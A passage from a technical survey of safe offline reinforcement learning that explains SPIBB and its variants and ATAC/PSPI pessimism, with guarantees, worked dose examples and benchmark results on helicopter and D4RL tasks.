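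In a problem with continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so counting exact matches does not work. For a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts. Each record of the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the pseudo-count, and it adds more the closer its state is to the current one.

They then changed the training target of DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. DQN uses the highest estimate in the next state. SPIBB-DQN instead uses an average in which the rare actions keep their reference probabilities and the best well-recorded action gets the remaining probability. For the four-action state above, this gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.0, where DQN would use 4. An overestimate for a rare action can still affect the target, but only in proportion to how often the reference policy takes that action.

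Over 300 runs with data sets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, plain DQN was much worse than the reference on average, and its worst 10 per cent of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the reference on average when the threshold was at least 1, and also in its worst 10 per cent of runs when the threshold was at least 8. The theorem does not cover neural networks.

### Soft constraints

SPIBB treats a pair with nine records and a threshold of ten exactly like a pair with none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

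Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_ref(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. On the ward, the bounds for the low and middle doses were 0.26 and 0.59. Moving a share m of patients from the low to the middle dose therefore costs 0.85m, and a budget of 0.5 allows a shift of up to 59 percentage points. The high dose has no records, so its error bound is infinite and no patient can move to it.

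Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in the random problems when the reference policy was near-optimal, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Nadjahi and colleagues presented it as provably safe, but the proof for the full algorithm relied on the extra assumption that the average error bound one step later is at most κ times the present one, for some κ below 1/γ.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a state whose only action leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the first state has N records, the final states have N/n each on average, so their average error bound is at least √n times the first state's. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05, but two final states give at least 1.41.

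Scholl and colleagues repair the algorithm by also requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions have a non-negative average advantage over the reference in the estimated model. A theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues then limits the loss to εV_max/(1 − γ), where ε is the budget. Keeping the loss within 0.1 when V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95 requires a budget of at most 0.005, but the best budgets in Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments were between 0.5 and 2. Scholl and colleagues also found that the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful. The best SPIBB algorithm in their tests was a heuristic version without a proof.

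### When the reference policy is unknown

A hospital's log shows what doctors did, but not the probabilities with which they chose. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from the log and run SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB with the estimate. The allowed loss then grows by

2R_max/(1 − γ) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

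where R_max is the largest absolute reward and N is the number of complete trajectories. The probability of failure grows by 2δ′. Raising N∧ cannot reduce this extra loss. In the 25-state problem with R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, it would take about 25 million trajectories to bring it down to 0.1.

In practice, estimating the reference did much less harm. On random problems with 250,000 repetitions, both algorithms had slightly higher mean returns with the estimated reference than with the true one, although SPIBB's bad runs were worse when data were scarce. The harm was clearer in the helicopter results, which come from 1,000 data sets of each size. In the table, "beats reference" is the share of runs that scored above the true reference policy's average of 2.27, and the "1% level" is the score that 1 per cent of runs fell below. The estimated reference is a neural network trained to predict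 the recorded actions.

| Method | Steps in the data | Beats reference | Mean score | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true reference | 3,000 | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| SPIBB, estimated reference | 3,000 | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true reference | 3,000 | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated reference | 3,000 | 76.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 |
| RaMDP | 3,000 | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 |
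| SPIBB, true reference | 10,000 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated reference | 10,000 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true reference | 10,000 | 100.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated reference | 10,000 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| RaMDP | 10,000 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |

The SPIBB thresholds here were pseudo-counts of 1 for the smaller data sets and 3 for the larger ones. Double-DQN, an improved form of DQN with no safeguard, beat the reference in only 7.6 per cent of runs with 10,000 steps. A cruder estimate of the reference, based on pseudo-counts, scored only 1.26 when used as a policy, but Soft-SPIBB reached a mean of 3.45 using that estimate.

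Laroche and colleagues had reported no success with RaMDP on the helicopter, but they had only tried penalties κ of up to 0.1. Simão and colleagues used κ = 1, and RaMDP scored 3.16. With this penalty and enough data, RaMDP had a good mean but did poorly in its worst runs.

### Reducing the number of records

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the term 2^|S| from the guarantee. Its proof treats an action with many possible outcomes as an equivalent chain of yes-or-no steps. For example, the patient either recovers or doesn't, and if not, either stays stable or gets worse. Each step's probability is much easier to estimate than a distribution over all states. The chain has more steps to estimate, but the guarantee still requires fewer records overall. The logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), so the required number of records grows with the logarithm of the number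 of states instead of roughly in proportion to it. The chain is used only in the proof, and SPIBB itself does not change.

In the 25-state problem, this lowers the requirement from 32.8 million records per pair to 18.3 million. With 100 states, the requirement falls from 101 million to 22 million. A second bound, which uses the exact distribution of a two-outcome estimate, is tighter still. Even so, Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that the 100-state problem would need over 10 million records per pair, which they call infeasible.

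They therefore tested the new bounds indirectly. They picked a practical threshold for SPIBB, computed the loss it allowed, and found the lower threshold at which their own bounds allow the same loss. With the lower threshold, SPIBB needed about half as much data to start improving on the grid's reference policy. The comparison between the bounds is fair, but the loss allowed at such thresholds is still too large to be useful.

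*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* studies environments where some state-action pairs are known to share the same transition probabilities, though the values are unknown. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. A parametric version of SPIBB pools the data from pairs that share probabilities, so many more pairs reach the threshold.

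The same paper adds a way to discard actions before using any data. For each state, the method computes the return that can be guaranteed even if every chance event goes badly, and the return of each action if every chance event goes well. If an action's best-case return is below the state's guaranteed return, no optimal policy uses that action. The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

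Where it applied, each technique cut the data requirement by a factor of up to about 100. The tests used 1,024 repetitions and thresholds of 200 and 1,000. Pooling also made some bad runs worse, because one wrong estimate then affects many pairs. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in a rock-paper-scissors game reduced this effect. All the losses stayed within the allowed ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ was so large (41 and 19 in that game, and about 2,895 in a taxi simulation).

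### Adding a shield

SPIBB copies the reference policy's rare actions even if they are dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues combine it with a shield, a rule that forbids actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. Their method needs a list of unsafe and target states and a map of which transitions are possible. From the log, it computes an interval for each transition probability. It then calculates each action's worst-case chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the safest choices from then on. The shield forbids any action whose chance is above a limit θ. It also removes that action from the reference policy and divides its probability equally among the permitted actions. SPIBB then improves on this shielded reference.

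The improvement guarantee now compares the learned policy with the shielded reference, which may have a lower return than the original. The risk limit also applies to each decision separately, without counting earlier risks, so a policy that repeatedly takes small risks can exceed θ in total.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four benchmarks 1,000 times, with thresholds N∧ between 3 and 7. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, at every data size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies from small data sets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well.

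Some of this advantage must come from the map and the list of unsafe states, which ordinary SPIBB does not receive. With only three records of an action, the intervals cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so the shield relies mainly on this extra information.

SPIBB and these successors all need some way of counting records. Simão and colleagues call this the main limitation in larger problems, because pseudo-counts designed to encourage exploration were not reliable enough to identify every poorly recorded action, as the method requires. The helicopter task had only nine actions, and they left continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, to future work.

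## ATAC: the two-player game and its guarantee

Unlike SPIBB, a critic does not need counts of records, because it assigns a value to every action in every state. But where data are missing, as with the high dose on the ward, there are no records to correct that value against. One remedy is to consider every critic that fits the log and judge each policy by one that rates it unfavourably.

### Absolute pessimism

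Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set F of candidate critics, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent, and a set Π of candidate policies. For each policy π they form a version space, which contains the critics whose estimated Bellman error on the log is at most a tolerance ε. The method then solves

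maximise over π: min over f in the version space of π of f(s₀, π),

where s₀ is the starting state. This is absolute pessimism: each policy counts for the lowest return that any fitting critic gives it, and the method picks the policy for which that figure is highest.

Randomness in the outcomes makes the squared Bellman error hard to estimate. Suppose an action leads to a score of 0 or 6 with equal chance. A critic that rates the action at 3 is exactly right, but it misses every record by 3, so its average squared miss is 9. The estimate therefore subtracts the smallest average squared miss that any critic in F achieves for the same targets. Here that is also 9, so the estimated error is 0.

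The subtraction works only if F contains the correct prediction for every set of targets, meaning that for each critic f in F, the function R(s, a) + γ · E[f(s′, π)] is also in F. This assumption is called Bellman completeness. The method also assumes realizability, which here means that F contains the true value function Q^π of every candidate policy.

The tolerance has to be wide enough to keep Q^π in the version space despite sampling noise. If realizability holds exactly, Xie and colleagues set it to

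ε = 139 · V_max² · ln( |F||Π| / δ ) / n,

where n is the number of records and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of critics and policies. With a million of each and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4,260 · V_max²/n. The squared Bellman error cannot exceed V_max², so with fewer than about 4,300 records the version space excludes nothing.

With this tolerance, the learned policy falls short of any candidate policy π that the data cover by at most the order of

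V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C · ln( |F||Π| / δ ) / n ).

C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all critics in F, of the mean squared Bellman error on π's visits to the same error on the data. It is never larger than the ratio of visit frequencies defined earlier, and it can be much smaller. The bound does not include the number of states, on which SPIBB's requirement depends heavily. It depends instead on the logarithm of the sizes of F and Π.

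Other pessimistic methods subtract a separate penalty from the estimate for each action. A version space is less pessimistic because its tolerance limits the average error over the whole log, so no critic in it can be far too low everywhere at once. When critics are linear functions of d features and there are few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues needs about 1/d as many records as the best earlier penalty method.

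Safe policy improvement is a special case. The data cover the behaviour policy with C = 1, so if it is a candidate, the learned policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most the bound above with C = 1. But the result holds only if the tolerance is well chosen, and the right choice depends on how closely F can represent the true values, which is generally unknown.

### PSPI

Searching for the best worst case literally means evaluating every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues therefore also propose a practical algorithm, PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration). It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps:

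1. Find the critic f that minimises f(s₀, π) + λ · (estimated Bellman error), where π is the current policy and λ a fixed weight.
2. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by exp(η · f(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

With η = 1, if the critic rates two equally likely actions 0.5 and 0.7, the second step changes their probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55. The algorithm finally returns a mixture of all the policies it has produced. On the ward, using the mixture would mean drawing one of these policies at random for each new patient and following it throughout that patient's treatment.

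This convenience comes with a slower rate. With T rounds, the optimisation error shrinks as 1/√T, but each round also enlarges the set of policies the algorithm could produce, which raises the statistical error to the order of (T/n)^(1/3). The total error is smallest when T is of order n^(2/5), and it then shrinks as n^(−1/5). Halving it takes 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the exhaustive search. With linear critics the rate improves to n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes 8 times as much data.

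### The change to relative pessimism

A year later, four of the same five researchers changed what the critic minimises. The result is ATAC, short for Adversarially Trained Actor Critic. Writing μ for the behaviour policy, Cheng and colleagues define two quantities:

L(π, f) = E_μ[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

E(π, f) = E_μ[ (Bellman error of f under π)² ].

Both are averages over the states and actions in the data. L is the amount by which the critic rates π's actions above the recorded ones. If the critic were exactly right, so that f = Q^π, the performance difference lemma would make L equal to (1 − γ) · (J(π) − J(μ)), the true gain over the behaviour policy up to a constant factor. ATAC solves

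actor: maximise L(π, f^π) over π,

critic: f^π minimises L(π, f) + β · E(π, f) over f.

The critic thus makes π look as bad as possible relative to the recorded behaviour μ, subject to a penalty, weighted by β, for misfit with the data. A small β allows critics that are very unfavourable to π, but as β grows the critic must fit the data more closely. PSPI's critic lowers the value of π, whereas ATAC's critic lowers the difference in value between π and μ, which makes ATAC a form of relative pessimism. ATAC compares the two policies under the same critic, much as Petrik and colleagues compared two policies in the same possible world.

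This is a Stackelberg game. The actor, as leader, chooses a policy first, and the critic, as follower, responds to it. The actor's score takes that response into account, so the best policy is the one that scores highest after the critic's adversarial response. The two objectives are not exact opposites, because only the critic's includes the Bellman error.

The order of moves matters. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used earlier method, also lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. But in Cheng and colleagues' analysis, CQL first trains one critic to hold up against the best policy, then derives the policy from that critic. If the Bellman error has no weight, this critic rates all actions in a recorded state equally, so a policy derived from it is arbitrary and can be worse than the behaviour policy.

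ATAC instead becomes imitation at β = 0. The rewards then have no effect, and the critic may be any function in F. Suppose the doctors give the low dose to five sixths of the waiting patients and π gives it to half. A critic that rates the low dose 1 and the middle dose 0 makes L = 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33. If π gave the low dose more often than the doctors do, the opposite ratings would also make L negative. When F contains all such critics, only a copy of the behaviour policy avoids a negative L. Cheng and colleagues compare this case to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples.

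With a narrower F, the actor can do more than imitate even at β = 0. If all the critics in F rate the middle dose above the low dose, the actor can prescribe the middle dose to everyone without using any recorded rewards. Whoever chose F supplied the knowledge that the middle dose is better.

### Why the result is never worse than the behaviour policy

Proposition 3 of Cheng and colleagues states that J(π̂) ≥ J(μ) for the solution π̂ and every β ≥ 0. It makes two assumptions. The true value function Q^π of every candidate policy lies in F, and the behaviour policy μ is itself a candidate. The proposition also treats the averages as exact, as if the log were infinite. For any candidate π:

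(1 − γ) · (J(π) − J(μ)) = L(π, Q^π)

= L(π, Q^π) + β · E(π, Q^π)

≥ L(π, f^π) + β · E(π, f^π)

≥ L(π, f^π).

The first line is the performance difference lemma. The second adds zero, because the true value function has no Bellman error. The third holds because f^π minimises this sum over F, and Q^π is in F. The last drops a term that cannot be negative. The actor's score is therefore a lower bound on the true gain, up to the factor 1 − γ. Applying this to the solution π̂ gives

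(1 − γ) · (J(π̂) − J(μ)) ≥ L(π̂, f^π̂) ≥ L(μ, f^μ) = 0.

The middle inequality holds because π̂ has the highest score of all candidates and μ is one of them. The score of μ is zero for any critic because the recorded actions come from μ, so the two terms of L cancel.

The proof has the same structure as the one for robust regret, using the fact that the reference policy is a candidate whose gain over itself is zero. It doesn't require Bellman completeness or coverage of any other policy, and it holds even if f^π is a very poor estimate of Q^π. But the guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the log, which on the ward is what the doctors actually did rather than the written protocol.

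Both assumptions can fail. If doctors consider something that the log does not record, there may be no candidate policy that reproduces their behaviour, and then the best available score can be negative. A badly chosen F is more dangerous, because the method can then guarantee a gain for a policy that actually does worse than the doctors. Suppose two actions have rewards of 0.4 and 0.8 and the doctors use them equally, but every critic in F assigns the worse action a value at least 0.1 higher. At β = 0 the actor always chooses the worse action, so its true gain is −0.2 even though the guaranteed gain is 0.05.

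### An example with three actions

A simple example is a single decision with three actions, A, B and C. A gives a reward of 0.4 and B gives 0.8. The behaviour policy chooses each of these half the time, so its average reward is 0.6. C never appears in the log. The critic may assign each action any value between 0 and 1. Because nothing follows the decision, the Bellman error is the difference between the critic's value and the reward.

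Suppose the actor takes B with probability 1/2 + m and A with probability 1/2 − m. The critic then minimises

m · (f(B) − f(A)) + β · [ ½(f(A) − 0.4)² + ½(f(B) − 0.8)² ].

Setting the derivatives to zero gives f(A) = 0.4 + m/β and f(B) = 0.8 − m/β. The further the actor moves towards B, the more the critic narrows the difference between the two actions. The actor's score is

L = m · (0.4 − 2m/β) = 0.4m − 2m²/β,

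which is highest at m = β/10. The probability of B is therefore 1/2 + β/10 until it reaches 1 at β = 5.

| β | Probability of B | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Up to β = 5, the guaranteed gain is exactly half the true gain. Increasing β further doesn't change the policy and only tightens the guarantee.

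The actor never chooses C, even if C has a reward of 1. The data contain no record of C, so the critic assigns it a value of 0 as soon as the actor gives it any probability. The actor must then choose at least one of A and B less often than the behaviour policy does. The critic assigns that action a positive value, so the change lowers the actor's score. Raising β does not help, because β multiplies an error that is measured only on A and B.

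Absolute pessimism behaves differently in the same game. Its critic minimises the policy's own value, f(π), plus β times the squared error, so it lowers its value estimate for each recorded action in proportion to how often the actor takes that action. For β below 5/3, the actor's best choice is to take A with probability 0.2β, B with probability 0.4β, and C the rest of the time. At β = 1, the actor takes C 40 per cent of the time, and if C has zero reward, the expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The actor shifts probability to C because the critic already gives C the lowest possible value, so taking it more often causes no further reduction, while taking A and B less often raises their values. From β = 5/3 on, absolute and relative pessimism give the same policy. Absolute pessimism can therefore also work, but unlike relative pessimism, it is not safe when β is poorly chosen.

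Cheng and colleagues call this property robust policy improvement. It matters because someone with only logged data has no reliable way to choose β. They suggest starting at β = 0, where the policy imitates current practice, and raising β step by step while testing each policy in real use. Users then learn that β is too high only when performance drops.

### What remains true with a finite log

With finite data, ATAC's theoretical version alternates between critic and actor, as PSPI does. In each round, the critic minimises L + β · E as estimated from the data, and the actor then updates its policy with a no-regret procedure, such as PSPI's update rule. No-regret means that the actor's average shortfall against any fixed policy, measured by the critics from all rounds, tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The output is again a mixture of the policies from all K rounds.

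The alternating version does not converge exactly to the leader-follower solution, because each update does not account for how the critic will change in response. In the three-action example, its mixture's probability of B approaches 1/2 + β/5. At β = 1 this is 0.7, which gives a true gain of 0.08. The critic then assigns A and B the same value, 0.6, so L is zero. But by the third line of the proof, L + β · E is also a lower bound on the gain, and it equals 0.04.

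Proposition 6 gives the safety guarantee for this algorithm. With high probability, and apart from the actor's average regret,

J(μ) − J(learned) ≤ order of [ V_max/(1 − γ) · √(d/N) + β · V_max² · d/((1 − γ)N) ].

N is the number of records, and d measures the size of the two sets and equals ln(|F||Π|/δ) when they are finite. The second term arises because β multiplies the sampling noise in the estimated Bellman error. The possible loss tends to zero for any β that grows more slowly than N.

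Theorem 5 concerns a more ambitious goal, which is to compete with the best policy that the data cover. It also assumes Bellman completeness. For any candidate π,

J(π) − J(learned) ≤ order of [ V_max · √C/(1 − γ) · (d/N)^(1/3) ] + off-support term,

again apart from the average regret. This requires a β of the order of (N/d)^(2/3)/V_max, according to the formal version in the paper's appendix.

The exponent 2/3 in β comes from balancing two errors, the critic's Bellman error and a noise term. The critic's objective is at most V_max at the true value function, and L is never below −V_max, so the critic's mean squared Bellman error cannot exceed 2V_max/β. The Bellman error is therefore typically about √(V_max/β), which falls as β rises. The noise term, β · V_max² · d/N, rises with β. The two errors are equal when β is about (N/d)^(2/3)/V_max, and each is then about V_max · (d/N)^(1/3).

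The table compares the largest term of each guarantee for a million records, with every other quantity in the formulas set to 1.

| β | Possible loss against the behaviour policy | Possible shortfall against the best covered policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | no guarantee |
| 1,000 (N^(1/2)) | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 (N^(2/3)) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 (N) | 1 | 1 |

The safety bound remains of order N^(−1/2) for β up to order N^(1/2). The larger β suited to finding the best policy the log can support loosens the bound to order N^(−1/3), so halving the possible loss takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much. A hospital that cares mainly about avoiding harm would therefore choose a smaller β than one pursuing that goal.

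The safety bound shrinks faster because the critic's errors cancel. In the proof, the shortfall against a policy π contains the critic's Bellman error averaged over the data, minus the same error averaged over the state-action pairs π visits. The two averages are equal when π is the behaviour policy but differ for any other policy, in which case the critic has to be accurate.

Unlike SPIBB's bounds, ATAC's do not depend on the number of states. In the 25-state problem from the SPIBB calculations, a million critics and a million policies give d ≈ 31. With a small β, limiting the loss to 0.1 takes about 1.2 million records in total, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. SPIBB's theorem required 32.8 million records for each state-action pair. The reduction depends on the assumption that, for each of the million policies, at least one of the million critics is right.

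The guarantee is much weaker for long tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a million records, returns go up to 10 and the possible loss is about 0.55, again up to the constant. With γ = 0.99 and the same number of records, returns go up to 100 and the possible loss is about 55. Neural networks also represent candidate sets far larger than a million functions.

The N^(−1/3) rate in Theorem 5 is better than PSPI's n^(−1/5), but Cheng and colleagues point out that the improvement comes from limiting the set of policies. With PSPI's unrestricted set, the two guarantees would be identical. A version of ATAC with a fixed tolerance instead of the weight β would reach N^(−1/2), but they consider it impractical to implement.

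### The off-support term

Theorem 5 splits the visits of the comparison policy π into a part that the data cover and a remainder. The off-support term is the critic's Bellman error summed over that remainder and divided by 1 − γ. The data do little to limit this term. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, Bellman errors can be as large as 10. If 5 per cent of π's visits fall outside the data, the term can reach 0.05 × 10/0.1 = 5, half the range of possible returns. ATAC may therefore fail to match a good policy that leaves the data, but safety is not threatened, because the behaviour policy never leaves its own data.

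The term disappears if the data cover π entirely, and it is small if π rarely leaves the data. It can also be small for a policy that constantly leaves the data, if any critic in F that is wrong outside the data must also be wrong on the data. Xie and colleagues show that the off-support error in their method vanishes when all the critics in the version space agree closely enough outside the data.

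The three-action example illustrates this if the actions are doses of 1 unit (A), 2 units (B) and 2.5 units (C). Suppose the true values lie on a straight line, so that C has a true value of 1, and F contains only critics whose values also lie on a straight line. An unfavourable critic can then no longer give C a value of 0 without also changing the values of A and B, and L becomes the slope of the critic's line times the increase in the average dose. The best increase is β/10 of a unit, so once β exceeds 5 it is more than half a unit, which the actor can reach only by using C. At β = 10 the actor always takes C, with a guaranteed gain of 0.2 and a true gain of 0.4.

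For the policy that always takes this dose, the ratio of visit frequencies is infinite because the dose never appears in the log. Measured through the critics, C = 5 for the same policy, as it would be for an action that makes up a fifth of the data. The unrecorded dose counts as reasonably well covered only because the method assumes a straight line. The log can't be used to test that assumption, since a straight line fits any two recorded doses perfectly. If 2.5 units were toxic and had a reward of only 0.2, the method would make the same decision and still predict a gain of 0.2, but the result would be a loss of 0.4.

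### Where the theory stands

ATAC's safety guarantee does not require completeness, but competing with the best covered policy requires something like it. This is because realizability and good coverage alone are not enough to evaluate a policy accurately, whatever the algorithm, according to a proof that Jiang and Xie report. Enlarging F makes realizability easier to satisfy, but it does not necessarily do the same for completeness. As Jiang and Xie explain, each critic added to F brings a new prediction that F must also contain.

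Jiang and Xie describe relative pessimism as an objective that works for any reference policy. Its safety guarantee is the same as that of robust regret. Competing with other policies as well requires data that cover the reference, which is always the case when the reference is the behaviour policy.

*Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) brings the theory closer to practice by using neural networks for both policy and critic and by allowing for dependence between records. Earlier analyses treated the records as independent draws, although consecutive steps of one patient's treatment depend on each other. The paper also replaces β with a tolerance on the Bellman error. Its error bound has one part that shrinks with more data and another that becomes negligible when the tolerance is tight. But the first part shrinks much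 more slowly as the number of variables describing a state grows, unless the data vary in only a few dimensions or the true functions are simple. The paper analyses only the exact solution of the game and leaves the algorithms that approximate it to future work.

The main gap is in finding that solution. Cheng and colleagues know of a no-regret procedure that is provably efficient in time and memory, but only for linear critics with a matching form of policy. PSPI's update needs every past critic to compute the current policy, and it has to rescale probabilities over all actions, which is impractical when there are very many. For robots with continuous actions, researchers normally train a separate policy network instead. Such a network cannot adjust its behaviour in each state independently, so improving it in one state may worsen it in another. An update that is good on average over the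 data may then be bad in the states that a better policy would visit. Jiang and Xie list efficient training of separate policy networks as an open problem.

In the theory, the critic minimises the Bellman error over all time steps at once, but practical implementations mostly train it on its own earlier estimates. In a task with a fixed number of steps, this amounts to fitting the values of the last decision first, freezing them, and working backwards. As Jiang and Xie note, pessimism about the starting state can then hardly influence the values of later decisions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

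## ATAC in practice: the neural-network version and its tests

In every round, the theoretical version of ATAC finds the critic's exact best response and updates the actor with a no-regret procedure. Neither is possible with large neural networks, so Cheng and colleagues wrote a practical version that approximates both with small gradient steps. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 256 records at random from the log.
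2. Move the critic a small step towards a lower L + β · E on those records, and scale its weights back if they have grown too large.
3. Move the actor a much smaller step towards a higher L.

Before this game starts, the actor spends 200,000 steps learning to imitate the recorded actions. The game itself then takes 1.8 million steps.

### What the steps keep from the theory

The critic's step size is 0.0005, and the actor's is a thousand times smaller. The actor hardly moves while the critic adapts, so the critic stays close to its best response, as the follower in the game should. The actor's small steps also resemble the gradual updates of no-regret methods. But both networks use Adam, a standard gradient method with no proven no-regret guarantee for neural networks. ATAC's safety bound includes the actor's average regret, so without such a guarantee the bound does not carry over to the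 practical version.

Cheng and colleagues chose the two step sizes without using the simulator. ATAC imitates the recorded behavior at β = 0, so they ran it at that setting on two Hopper datasets and kept the pair that reproduced the recorded actions most closely.

The theory assumes that every critic's values lie between 0 and V_max, but a network's output has no such bounds. At β = 0, a critic that makes L equal to −0.33 could make it −0.66 by doubling all its values, and could keep lowering L this way without limit. The implementation therefore replaces the assumption with a cap on the size of the weights in each layer, which was more reliable than a penalty on large weights.

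The actor outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over actions, with a minimum width that keeps it from settling too early on a poor action. ATAC has two critics, but the actor uses only one. Many related methods give the actor the lower of two critics' estimates. Doing this in ATAC at low β made the actor's loss alternate between the critics, and the actor no longer imitated properly.

The theoretical algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds, while the practical version returns a single network, either the last one or the best of nine saved during training. In tests, this network always takes the action at the centre of its bell curve.

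### The mixed loss

Reducing the critic's Bellman error is the hardest part of training. The usual method, bootstrapping, trains the critic towards targets computed from a delayed copy of itself. If the critic values waiting at 7 and the day after at 6, training moves the 7 towards 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The copy then changes too, which changes the target, and the critic's errors can grow without limit when the actor behaves very differently from the recorded policy. A common precaution is to train two critics and use the lower of their delayed estimates in the target, but Cheng and colleagues found that this alone did not make training stable.

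An older method, the residual algorithm, uses the current critic on both sides of the equation. This keeps the objective fixed, which makes training stable. But the critic can also reduce the mismatch by raising the 6, even if the recorded outcomes support that value. Learning can be extremely slow, and random outcomes bias the result. The theoretical version of ATAC subtracts an estimate of this noise, but the practical version does not.

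ATAC's loss, called DQRA (double Q residual algorithm), is a weighted average of the two:

(1 − w) · residual error + w · bootstrapped error, with w = 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues varied w on three Hopper datasets, with ten random seeds each. Bootstrapping alone (w = 1) made training unstable, and the error diverged on hopper-medium-replay. Using only the residual error kept training stable but produced poor policies. Values in between usually did much better than either extreme.

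Researchers are still working on this instability. *AdamO* (2026) tests network normalisation and a new optimiser on datasets cut to 10,000 samples. TD3+BC, a standard actor-critic method with an added imitation term, scored 32.6 on hopper-medium-expert without either, 80.6 with layer normalisation and 84.2 with the new optimiser.

### Scores on D4RL

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 D4RL datasets, half from running robots and half from a robotic hand. The only setting that varied between datasets was β, which could be 0 or a power of four from 1/256 to 256. They trained with ten random seeds at each value, ran the resulting policies in the simulator, and reported the median score at the best β.

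They also tested a version with absolute pessimism, which was the first implementation of PSPI.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC, last | ATAC, best saved | Absolute, last | Absolute, best saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.8 | 102.1 | 102.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 39.7 | 41.6 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 112.6 | 46.5 | 83.0 |
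| hopper-medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 102.8 | 94.8 | 103.5 |
| halfcheetah-random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| pen-expert | 105.7 | 136.2 | 159.5 | 97.7 | 154.4 |
| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 79.3 | 61.7 | 106.1 |
| relocate-human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On hopper-medium-replay, both versions learned an expert-level policy from data of mostly poor behaviour. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the absolute version scored well below the behaviour policy even at its best β, while ATAC scored far above it. On hopper-medium, the absolute version had the higher final score, but the interquartile ranges of the runs overlap, and the best saved networks scored nearly the same. ATAC did badly on halfcheetah-random, where CQL scored 35.4. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their fixed step size, which was too small for training to converge there.

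The absolute version's failures on the medium-expert data may be due to that implementation. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by an overlapping team, mainly studies training on wrong rewards but also includes runs with the true ones. In those runs, PSPI scored 86.7 on halfcheetah-medium-expert and 108.9 on hopper-medium-expert, compared with 39.7 and 46.5 in 2022.

### Does the improvement hold for every β?

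ATAC was designed to be safe at any reasonable β, so testing its main claim requires scores across a range of β, not only at the best one. Cheng and colleagues therefore plotted the best saved network's score against β. On the running robots, this score stayed above the behaviour policy's except at very large β, where sampling noise should also dominate according to the theory. On the Hopper dataset with the clearest contrast, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version beat it only in a narrow range.

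However, picking the best of nine networks hides the bad ones. A stricter check pools the policies from all values of β, all seeds and all stages of training after the imitation phase. The table gives each policy's change in return as a fraction of the behaviour policy's return, so −0.9 means a 90% loss.

| Dataset | 10th percentile | 30th | 50th | 70th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
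| hopper-medium-replay | −1.0 | −0.9 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
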